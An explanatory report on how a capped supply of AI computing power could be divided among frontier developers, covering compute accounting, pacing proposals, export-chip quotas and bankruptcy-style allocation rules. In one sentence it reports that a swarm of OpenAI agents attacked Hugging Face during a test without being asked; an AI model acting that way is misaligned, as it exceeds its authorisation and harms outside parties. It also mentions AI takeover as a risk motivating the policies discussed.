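# Dividing a capped supply of computing power among AI developers, and conflicts of interest in the body that does it

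## What compute is and why people propose to cap it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, which AI developers buy or rent by the tens of thousands and run in large data centres. "Developers" here means the companies that train models at or near the frontier of capability. Since 2023, researchers, legislators, employees of the developers and the head of one developer have proposed limits on AI development, including some on compute, mostly to delay more capable systems until safety work catches up. A cap is a limit on the compute that developers may use for a stated purpose in a stated period, and a quota is one developer's share of the cap. As of early December 2026, no country was reported to have a general cap in force. If a government adopted one, someone would have to decide how much compute each developer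 gets. The developers know the most about the subject, but they also have the most to gain or lose from the decision.

### How compute is counted

The smallest unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. During training, a computer runs data through the model, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) operations, or just under 10^25. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many, but a developer with many customers runs it around the clock.

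A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. It measures how much hardware is used, not how many operations the hardware performs. The H100, announced by the American company Nvidia in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. In practice, training runs get perhaps 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so an H100-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. A run of 10^25 operations would therefore take about seven million H100-hours, which is equivalent to using 10,000 chips for a month or 100,000 chips for three days.

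Developers own chips of different ages and makes, and the H100-equivalent puts them on one scale by expressing each as a number of equally useful H100s. By speed of arithmetic, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and its later B200 as a little over two. But a chip's usefulness also depends on the task. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. It is worth a small fraction of an H100 for training, but can come close to a whole one for running finished models, where memory speed is often the limit. A rule that fixes a single conversion rate therefore favours developers whose chips it undercounts. Developers do not all own the same chips, and Google, for instance, trains its models on chips of its own design.

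### Why chips are easier to limit than ideas or talent

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for governing AI through its hardware. Sastry and several co-authors worked at OpenAI, one of the largest developers, at the time. AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use of them doesn't leave less for others. Compute, however, comes from chips, which are physical objects, and a chip being used for one developer's training run can't be used for another's at the same time.

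Sastry and colleagues derive several practical advantages from this. A large training run is detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in one large data centre and a great deal of electricity. Hardware is also excludable, meaning that an owner or a government can keep a particular user from using it, which is much harder with a published algorithm. Compute comes in amounts that a company can report and an inspector can check. Only a few companies control several key steps of the supply chain. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also treats that supply chain as a significant source of leverage, although its author is fairly pessimistic about restraint in practice, even within a single country.

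The advantages are real but limited. An inspector can find a data centre without learning what its chips are doing. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a site being used to train a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Restricted chips also reach buyers who are barred from having them. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these allegations as part of the background to a push in Congress for tighter export controls. Controls on chip sales to China are the closest existing thing to a limit on compute, but they restrict buyers abroad and let American developers buy as many chips as they can afford.

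A deeper weakness is that compute is only a stand-in for capability. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Sastry and colleagues note that the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, was a new idea that came out of work using about as much data and compute as earlier work. They also warn that small, specialised models can be dangerous with little compute. A fixed cap would slow developers for a time, but whoever sets it would have to keep lowering it to stop capability from rising.

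### How few companies hold it

Training a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars, and only five companies had been able to spend that much by the second quarter of 2026, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an industry survey by the newsletter Second Thoughts. The survey reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, which means it doubled roughly every five months. At that rate, a cap equal to this year's supply would be less than a quarter of next year's.

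The newsletter judged in the same quarter that two of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic, were leading, and that the other three were getting little success for their money. The ranking later shifted. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and that it claims first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. A body that had divided a cap in the spring according to which developers seemed to matter would have faced complaints by the autumn.

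Each company's chips are harder to count than the companies themselves, because developers own some of their hardware and rent much of the rest from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The same chip can be counted twice, once for the cloud company and once for the developer renting it. Several companies also have more than one role. Google designs chips, rents out data centres, and trains models that compete with those of its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

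The industry is even more concentrated further up the supply chain. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest circuits. This concentration helps governments because they have few companies to monitor. It also means that a body dividing a capped supply would deal with a handful of very large companies, each well able to argue for a bigger share.

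### From a draft treaty to bills in Congress

A draft treaty from autumn 2023 was an early proposal with numerical limits. It would have required states to prohibit AI systems that took more than 10^24 operations to develop and to regulate those above 10^21. States would have reported the locations of large concentrations of advanced chips. The parties would have reviewed the higher threshold every year until they had negotiated an international agency to take over the adjustments. Taken at face value, 10^24 operations is three days' work for 10,000 H100s, and 10^21 is less than four days' work for a single server with eight of them. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, at about twenty times the higher figure, so the proposed limit was below what developers had already used. The draft also defined an operation as a 32-bit one, although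 developers train mostly at 16 bits or fewer, so read literally it would have left most of the work uncounted.

More than two and a half years later, in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Pacing here means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI with a given capability. According to the think tank IFP, their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", claims that the companies are close to automating AI research fully, that doing so would carry serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. A GitHub user's copy of the public list from 28 July, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Employees know the work at first hand, and the number who signed is good evidence of worry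 inside the industry, though it doesn't show what kind of limit would work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for acting now. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he wrote, the models had become a "gold mine" for safety research, and an extra year or two would be very valuable.

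Amodei's plan, the most prominent call for pacing, has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries coordinate, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, coordination extends to authoritarian states, above all China. The plan names a compute limit as one option among several for the second step. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, lists three things that companies might agree to limit: the amount of training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Any such agreement between competitors raises antitrust problems. Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on inputs, according to The New Indian Express. He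 also runs Anthropic, which would receive a quota if compute were capped.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI quickly agreed that development should slow, while President Trump pushed back. In November Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation, including "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. The speed limit he describes is a waiting period measured in days. Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Freedom Bunker reports that he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period can be the same length for every company, so nobody has to divide a total among them.

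In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no compute threshold. The only figure comes from an opponent, Heffernan (2026), who writes in *Democrats' AI curbs are the dumbest idea in Washington* that the threshold covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the White House did not change hands.

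According to Heffernan, a separate Senate bill would halt the building of data centres above 20 megawatts, enough to power very roughly 14,000 H100s. Voters have also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Measures of this kind limit the supply of compute without setting quotas, but a halt to construction still divides the existing supply, because every company keeps the data centres it already has and latecomers get none.

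The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, comes closest to creating a legal power to cap compute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the draft on 4 December. It would allow CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, to make companies keep within bounds on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is plainly such an input, though the quoted wording does not name it. Companies would specify bounds and adhere to them, but the wording does not set a total for them to share. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, gives more detail on what a pause might require of each company's compute.

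### Setting, dividing, measuring, punishing

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute policy into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Their allocation category includes both changing the overall pace of AI progress and redistributing development among and within countries. For a cap, it is better to separate these, which gives four jobs: setting the total, dividing it, measuring what each developer uses, and punishing excess. One organisation could do all four, or a legislature could set the total and leave the rest to others.

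Developers' interests partly align on three of these jobs. A higher total gives all of them more room, and accurate measurement and penalties strong enough to deter cheating protect companies that keep to their quotas from rivals that don't. Their interests conflict over division, because the quotas have to add up to the cap. Suppose the cap is one million H100-equivalents for a year and five developers start with 200,000 each. If one of them persuades the administering body (the organisation that divides the cap) that it deserves 240,000, the other four lose an average of 10,000 each. Trade could reduce the loss, since a developer with little use for its last few thousand chips could sell the right to use them, but somebody would still have to set the initial quotas.

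Competition between the companies also raises the stakes. Amodei wrote in November, by Freedom Bunker's account, that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a modest change in shares could alter who leads. In his September essay, he presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is plausible if every developer gives up the same proportion of its compute, but the shares would differ depending on whether the proportion is based on last year's use, chips in hand or chips on order. Amodei also compared a speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side its deterrent, as ABC News reported. Those treaties offer little guidance on dividing compute, because two governments bargained over the numbers for themselves and nobody had to allocate shares to five or more competing companies.

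The conflict also extends beyond the second job. When an official decides how many H100s an H20 is worth, or which training runs count towards a quota, that measurement moves compute from one company to another. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei's November essay has pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who would hold power over it, an objection Freedom Bunker relays approvingly. He was attacking a speed limit, but the complaint applies more strongly to a cap, because each ruling would help one company at another's expense, and the officials would know both by name.

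## What exactly is capped, and what is left to divide

How much an administering body has to decide depends on what the law limits. Proposals and existing rules contain four kinds of cap:

- A run ceiling sets the most operations that any single training run may take.
- A share cap sets the largest fraction of its own compute that a developer may spend on a given purpose. The purpose is usually capabilities research, meaning the training, experiments and internal model use that make AI systems more capable.
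- A fixed total sets the amount that all developers together may use.
- A supply limit sets the number of chips that each buyer may receive.

Only a fixed total of compute requires someone to set a quota for each company. The other caps apply the same number to every company, but share caps and supply limits still affect how much compute each one gets, and they can have opposite effects.

### Limits on a single run

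The draft treaty of 2023 would have prohibited training runs above 10^24 operations, which amounts to a run ceiling. Under such a ceiling, one developer's run doesn't use up another's allowance, so nobody has to divide up computing power. A ceiling is stricter than the compute thresholds in current laws. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, treats thresholds as a way to pick out potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. A developer that crosses such a threshold must do more reporting or testing but may continue training.

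A run ceiling limits the size of each run but not the number of runs, and it doesn't restrict small experiments. Under it, a developer with 400,000 chips can still do four times as much research as one with 100,000. Anthropic's recent delay is a small example of research continuing without a large run. The company postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next flagship model from November to January, and Amodei expects the smaller research that continued to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the Substack writer felipecalerof, keeps a run ceiling only as a backstop. Its main limits are a hard cap on total research compute and, below that cap, a progressive tax that would fall most heavily on the largest users.

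Some limits apply to measures other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and the company's chief executive hopes the field will agree on common limits. A common limit on perplexity would need no quotas either. But the blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure covers only pretraining, and that scores vary with the training data and how a model splits text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare.

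### Limits on a share of each developer's compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published one share cap in August 2026 and another in November. The August version limits capabilities research by setting minimums for other uses of compute. In one example, each company would have to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on external inference (running finished models for customers) and at least 25 per cent on safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving no more than 5 per cent for capabilities research. The safety minimum would start at around 5 per cent and rise once that research was advancing safety without advancing capabilities too much.

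If companies must publish their safety research, the regulator doesn't have to make the hard judgment of what counts as safety work. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety work would pay for the chips and then share the results with its rivals. The inference minimum has a different loophole, because customers' conversations are useful training data. To close it, companies would have to agree not to train on those conversations or buy data generated by outside AI systems.

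To estimate the effect, the group assumed that the minimums start when AI has fully automated software engineering. It also assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, bringing the effective total to 10 per cent of all compute. The group concedes that, with any constant percentage, most of the extra time comes while systems are still fairly weak, when time is worth less. Regulators would adjust the percentages as they measured capabilities.

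*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the group's November proposal, replaces the two minimums with a direct maximum. It would limit capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's compute, and an independent auditor would verify the company's reports of how it uses that compute. Work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research even if it also makes AI safer. In the paper's example of an unrestricted company, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent.

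Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up a more durable regime. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

The estimate assumes that the cap takes effect within about six weeks of publication. The length of any delay also depends on how fast companies add chips. Cutting research's share of a company's computing power from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, or slightly more than two doublings. If the company's fleet doubled every five months, 15 per cent of it would match the original 64 per cent after ten or eleven months. If the fleet doubled every seven months, this would take about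 15 months. The estimated delay of one year falls between the two, although the calculation leaves out better algorithms and AI's own contribution to research.

By this arithmetic, the company stays a fixed number of months behind where it would have been. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step up in capability requires a multiple of the previous step's compute, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. By contrast, in the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, so the delay gets longer every year.

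It is debatable whether the cut should fall on research at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, lowers that chance to 51 per cent in the paper's baseline. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how much safety research helps. If they are roughly right, requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety research could by itself achieve most of the benefit, without research quotas for developers to fight over.

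### Four developers and an unstated quota

A share cap applies the same percentage to every developer, so it looks neutral. Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, hold 400,000, 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a law lets each use 30 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. The table shows the results in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
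| Compute held | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted research at 30% | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 300 |
| Permitted research at 30% after A doubles its fleet | 240 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 420 |
| Permitted research at 21.4%, which restores the total | 171.4 | 64.3 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 300 |

Under a 30 per cent share cap, A is allowed to do four times as much research as D because it held four times as many chips when the law took effect. Giving out free quotas in proportion to past use or holdings is called grandfathering, and emissions and fishing regulators argue about it openly. A share cap does the same thing implicitly, so legislators could adopt one without debating whether A deserves 120,000 chips and D 30,000.

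A share cap also doesn't fix the total amount of computing power used for research. If A doubles its fleet to 800,000 chips, its permitted research rises to 240,000 chips and the total for all developers rises from 300,000 to 420,000. A's share of the permitted research rises from 40 to 57 per cent. The extra research is expensive, since A has to find customers or some other permitted use for 280,000 of its 400,000 new chips. Still, a company that expects research to be worth a great deal has a reason to buy more chips than its customers need.

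To bring the total back to 300,000, the regulator would have to lower the percentage to 21.4. B, C and D would each lose more than a quarter of their permitted research, although none of them had bought any new chips, and A would still be allowed more than before. The regulator could instead hold A to its old 120,000 and leave the other limits unchanged. Either way, it would be dividing a total among named companies, which the share cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

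A share cap keeps some chips out of research but leaves them in the data centres. On the day the cap lapsed, developer A could go from 240,000 H100-equivalents of research compute to 800,000. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a more serious form of this objection to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed deal in which the United States and China would halt software progress while they built up large amounts of compute. If the deal broke down, the stored compute would speed up the intelligence explosion that the deal was meant to prevent.

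### Would a share cap treat companies equally?

The AI Futures Project claims that a slowdown based on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally, and that a government could not use it to punish a company it disliked. The group is comparing this with a regime in which assessors judge how much risk each company creates, and the comparison is persuasive. An official who wanted to hurt a company could pressure a risk assessor, and nobody could prove that the resulting judgment was biased. Bias would be much harder to hide in a single published percentage. The group admits that a company could bribe officials to overlook a breach, but argues that such corruption is easier to catch.

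However, the claim is too strong if taken literally, because equal percentages can have unequal effects. An H100 usually performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take A about 7 days and D about 30 if each company used its whole fleet. If each could use only 30 per cent, A would need 25 days and D would need 99. The ratio between their times is unchanged, but A's head start grows from about three weeks to more than ten.

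The August minimums would also favour companies with many customers. Suppose D can find customers for only 35,000 of its 100,000 chips, and idle chips don't count as compute used. External inference has to make up 70 per cent of what D runs, so D can run no more than 50,000 chips. Its 5 per cent for capabilities research is then 2,500 chips instead of 5,000. A start-up with no product yet could do no research on its own chips, however small its fleet.

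Officials would also have to decide whether rented chips count as the compute of the company that owns them or the company that rents them. If A rents out half its 400,000 chips, as the big cloud firms do, a 30 per cent limit on research would allow it 120,000 chips if the rented ones count as A's and 60,000 if they don't. A government could therefore favour or punish A through that definition without changing the percentage. It could also choose which companies count as frontier developers, or time the start of the cap to catch a rival in the middle of a training run. Under IFP's proposal, compute would move out of automated AI research only once that research exceeds a risk threshold, so the decision that a developer has crossed the threshold would also be worth influencing.

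### A fixed total for everyone

A fixed total stops chip purchases from increasing the amount of research. If the law sets a total of 300,000 H100-equivalents for the four developers, A's new chips don't raise it. But the total doesn't determine whether A should have 120,000, as before, or 171,400 because its fleet is larger, or whether D should have 30,000 or an equal share of 75,000. Formulas, auctions and awards for merit would each divide the total differently, and the administering body would have to defend its choice to the companies that would have received more under another method.

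More than two dozen researchers would instead limit the total by restricting which chips are made. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them describe a pause of perhaps ten years in which manufacturers switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. There would be no new training chips to ration, but, as with a halt to building data centres, companies would keep the chips they already had unless a further rule required them to retire or share them.

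### Chip export limits as quotas

Export controls have already included numerical limits on AI chips. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last week, in January 2025. Eighteen close allies could buy American chips freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Each of the more than 100 countries in between had a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents up to 2027, which its government could double by signing an agreement with the United States. Approved companies had separate, larger allowances. The rule did not divide a country's quota among its other buyers, so those who applied for licences early would have had the advantage.

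Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal, complaining that it had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. The country quotas never operated, so they offer no evidence of how buyers would have shared them. The repeal shows how quickly an unpopular division can become a reason to scrap the whole rule.

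Limits on sales to China lasted longer. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. This limit has the same weakness as a share cap, because the more chips Nvidia sells in the US, the more it may sell to China.

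Officials had also set a cap of one million H200s for China. Early in 2026 they discussed a further limit of 75,000 for each Chinese company, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*. AMD's comparable MI325 chips would count towards the company limit. That limit was less than half of what companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance had told Nvidia they wanted, but enough to fill a data centre of roughly 100 megawatts.

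The proposal became a licence term. By mid-May, Commerce had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to anonymous sources cited in a Reuters report, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (Khaleej Times, 2026), although no chips had yet arrived. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the allowance at up to 100,000 each. Another Reuters report, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), put American approvals at nearly 900,000 AI chips over six months. If most of those were H200s, the figure is roughly equal to ten allowances of 75,000 to 100,000 chips.

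The uniform allowance in these licences only partly guarded against favouritism. It was the same for every approved buyer, large or small, but Commerce decided which companies to approve. A statutory cap would leave officials less discretion because it would apply to every developer by default, without officials having to approve each one.

A supply limit and a share cap also have different effects on large and small companies. If A, B, C and D could each buy 75,000 new chips, A's fleet would grow by 19 per cent and D's by 75 per cent. The limit would narrow the relative gap between them, provided that D could pay for its chips. A company could get more chips under the limit by passing off a subsidiary as a separate buyer.

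The American limit ended up mattering little because China imposed a tighter one. In July, Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to request approval, stating how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Of these cases, this comes closest to a government dividing a limited total of compute among named AI developers.

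Several major internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. The similar amounts suggest officials gave little weight to a company's size or stated needs. But the figures come from unnamed sources, and China was restricting imports to protect its own chipmakers, not to slow AI.

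A limit on purchases also doesn't cover rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets roughly a fifth of its AI compute through remote access to data centres abroad. A US rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule covers any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, including foreign subsidiaries, but it doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. The Commerce Department expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will decide them case by case, with no stated criteria.

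## Free quotas set by a formula

When officials license chips case by case, a company that loses out can't easily tell whether the decision was fair. A published formula is easier to check, because anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation. Officials still have discretion, but they use it earlier, when they choose the formula and its data. The US acid rain programme and the European Union's carbon market both began by giving companies most permits free, largely based on past activity.

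A formula for free quotas has to assign each developer a claim, such as the compute it used last year or the amount it says it needs, and then reduce the claims until their total fits under the cap.

### Dividing too little among competing claims

Economists know the second step as the bankruptcy problem, because it also arises when a bankrupt estate can't pay all its creditors. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates its formal study to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, who drew on cases from antiquity and the Middle Ages. In the standard model, nobody receives less than zero or more than their claim, and the awards add up to the estate. For compute, the estate is the cap. Let E be the cap, c a developer's claim, S the sum of all claims and x the developer's quota. Three rules are central:

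- Proportional division: x = c × E / S. Everyone receives the same fraction of their claim.
- Constrained equal awards: x = min(c, λ). Everyone receives the same amount, λ, unless they claimed less.
- Constrained equal losses: x = max(0, c − λ). Everyone gives up the same amount, λ, unless they claimed less than that, in which case they get nothing.

In the last two rules, λ is the number that makes the quotas add up to E. Thomson traces proportional division to Aristotle and the other two rules to Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher.

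Suppose the law sets a fixed total of 300,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research, and developers A, B, C and D each claim 60 per cent of their fleets. The table shows the results in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 240 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 600 |
| Proportional division | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 300 |
| Equal awards | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 300 |
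| Equal losses | 160 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 300 |

The claims add up to twice the cap, so proportional division halves each claim. Under equal awards, each developer would get 75,000, but D claimed only 60,000, so the spare 15,000 is divided among the other three. Under equal losses, the developers must give up 300,000 between them. D can give up only the 60,000 it claimed, so each of the others must give up 80,000.

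Each rule can be defended as fair. Proportional division treats every claimed chip alike, whoever claims it. Equal awards protects small claimants, and it suits people who think that a developer's past spending on chips gives it no special right to do risky research. Equal losses cuts every claim by the same number of chips, until a claim reaches zero. Its defenders could say that A has built its business around a large research programme and shouldn't have to give up more chips than B does, but it shuts D out of research.

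The table also shows which rule favors each developer. A and B do best under equal losses, while C and D do best under equal awards. Proportional division is the second choice of all four, so regardless of its merits, it would be the obvious compromise if they had to agree on a rule among themselves.

In 1985 Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler published an analysis of a fourth rule, the Talmud rule, which explains a set of divisions in the Talmud that had long puzzled scholars. If the estate is less than half the sum of the claims, the rule applies equal awards to half of each claim (x = min(c/2, λ)). If the estate is larger, everyone gets half their claim, and the rest is divided by applying equal losses to the other half (x = max(c/2, c − λ)). A cap of 300,000 is exactly half the claims, so the result is the same as proportional division. With a cap of 200,000, A, B and C would get about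 57,000 each and D 30,000. With 400,000, they would get about 183,000, 123,000, 63,000 and 30,000.

D's quota is 30,000 in all these cases, and at any cap between 120,000 and 480,000. That could be useful if a government had to keep lowering the cap as researchers learned to get more from each chip. The larger developers would absorb the early cuts, and a small one could plan its research without worrying about each revision.

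### What happens when developers inflate their claims

The table takes the claims as given, but developers would report their own claims and could inflate them. If A claims 360,000 instead of 240,000, proportional division gives it 150,000 instead of 120,000, and B, C and D fall to 75,000, 50,000 and 25,000. Equal awards still gives A 80,000. Equal losses gives A 240,000, its full honest claim, while B gets 60,000 and C and D get nothing. The administering body could ignore the part of any claim above the cap, since nobody could use more than that, but A would still get about 136,000 under proportional division.

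Equal awards is safer against A, but D could claim 75,000 instead of 60,000 and get all of it. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) explains that under every standard rule, a larger claim never reduces a claimant's award and may increase it. It also cites a 2012 result by Itai Ashlagi and colleagues that, under broad conditions, people who may claim any amount up to a common limit all end up with an equal share, or with the limit if that is smaller. In the example, all four developers would get 75,000 whichever rule was used.

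The obvious remedy is to demand evidence and punish false claims. Zumer and colleagues add this to the model as a cost for each true unit claimed and an equal or higher cost for each false unit. Honest claimants also bear a cost because they have to collect records and satisfy auditors. Everyone will report truthfully only if the cost of a true unit is never more than the least it could add to an award, and the cost of a false unit is never less than the most it could add.

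Under proportional division, each of the first chips A falsely claims gains it about 0.3 of a chip, so a penalty worth a third of a chip would deter it here. But a body that sets penalties in advance must allow for every possible set of claims. Zumer and colleagues prove that, with three or more claimants, proportional division, equal awards and equal losses guarantee honesty only if true claims cost nothing to prove and claiming a false unit costs at least the unit's full value. A variant of the Talmud rule tolerates the widest range of costs. With four developers, it guarantees honesty if proving a true unit costs at most a quarter of the unit's value and claiming a false one costs at least three quarters. In the example, it would give the developers 155,000, 95,000, 35,000 and 15,000 chips.

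The result assumes that each claimant has a true entitlement that evidence could establish. That assumption fits a developer's past compute use fairly well, because electricity bills and machine logs record it, but it doesn't fit a developer's need for compute next year. If A said it had ideas for using another 120,000 chips, no auditor could show that it was lying, so developers could exaggerate under a formula that starts from stated needs, whatever the penalty.

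Companies can also change the number of claimants by splitting or merging. Under equal awards, A could divide itself into four subsidiaries that each claimed 60,000. Each of the seven claimants would then get about 43,000, giving A's subsidiaries 171,000 in total, up from A's original 80,000. Under equal losses, companies can gain by merging. C and D get 40,000 in total as separate companies but would get 80,000 as one. Proportional division gives the same total either way, and O'Neill proved that it is the only rule that does so and also meets a few other basic conditions. With any other rule, the administering body would have to decide which companies count as one, including whether to count a start-up together with a large developer that holds a big stake in it.

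A cap would probably last for years, so developers would also ask to make up for earlier cuts. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Historical claims problems*, analyse a method that adds each claimant's past shortfalls to its current claim, applies one of the usual rules, and then adjusts the result so that nobody gets more than they currently claim. If the body used equal losses in the first year and proportional division with this adjustment in the second, D would get 40,000 in the second year instead of 30,000. If it used equal losses every year, D would never get anything, however much it was owed. The method also lets a developer benefit from a false claim in later years. Under proportional division, if A claimed 360,000 in the first year and an honest 240,000 in the second, it would get 132,000 in the second year instead of 120,000.

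### Claims from past use or from output

Grandfathering bases each developer's quota on its history, so nobody has to judge its plans. The usual argument for it is compensation. *EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014) describes how the acid rain programme gave owners of existing plants a predetermined number of free permits to make up for a change in the rules, while owners of new plants had to buy theirs. Developers who bought chips before anyone proposed a cap could make the same argument.

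The choice of baseline period can then make a large difference to a developer's quota. If legislators announce that next year's compute use will determine quotas, every developer has a reason to use as much as it can next year. A period that has already ended is safer, but in AI it goes out of date quickly. A developer whose fleet has doubled since the baseline year would get a quota based on half its current fleet. Officials may also let companies choose the period. The EU calculated a plant's historical output as its median year in either 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, whichever was higher, so a plant whose output fell in the financial crisis could use the earlier period.

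Equal shares avoid the problem of relying on data about past use. But they are fair only if a company is the right unit to count, and they make splitting a company as profitable as it is under equal awards.

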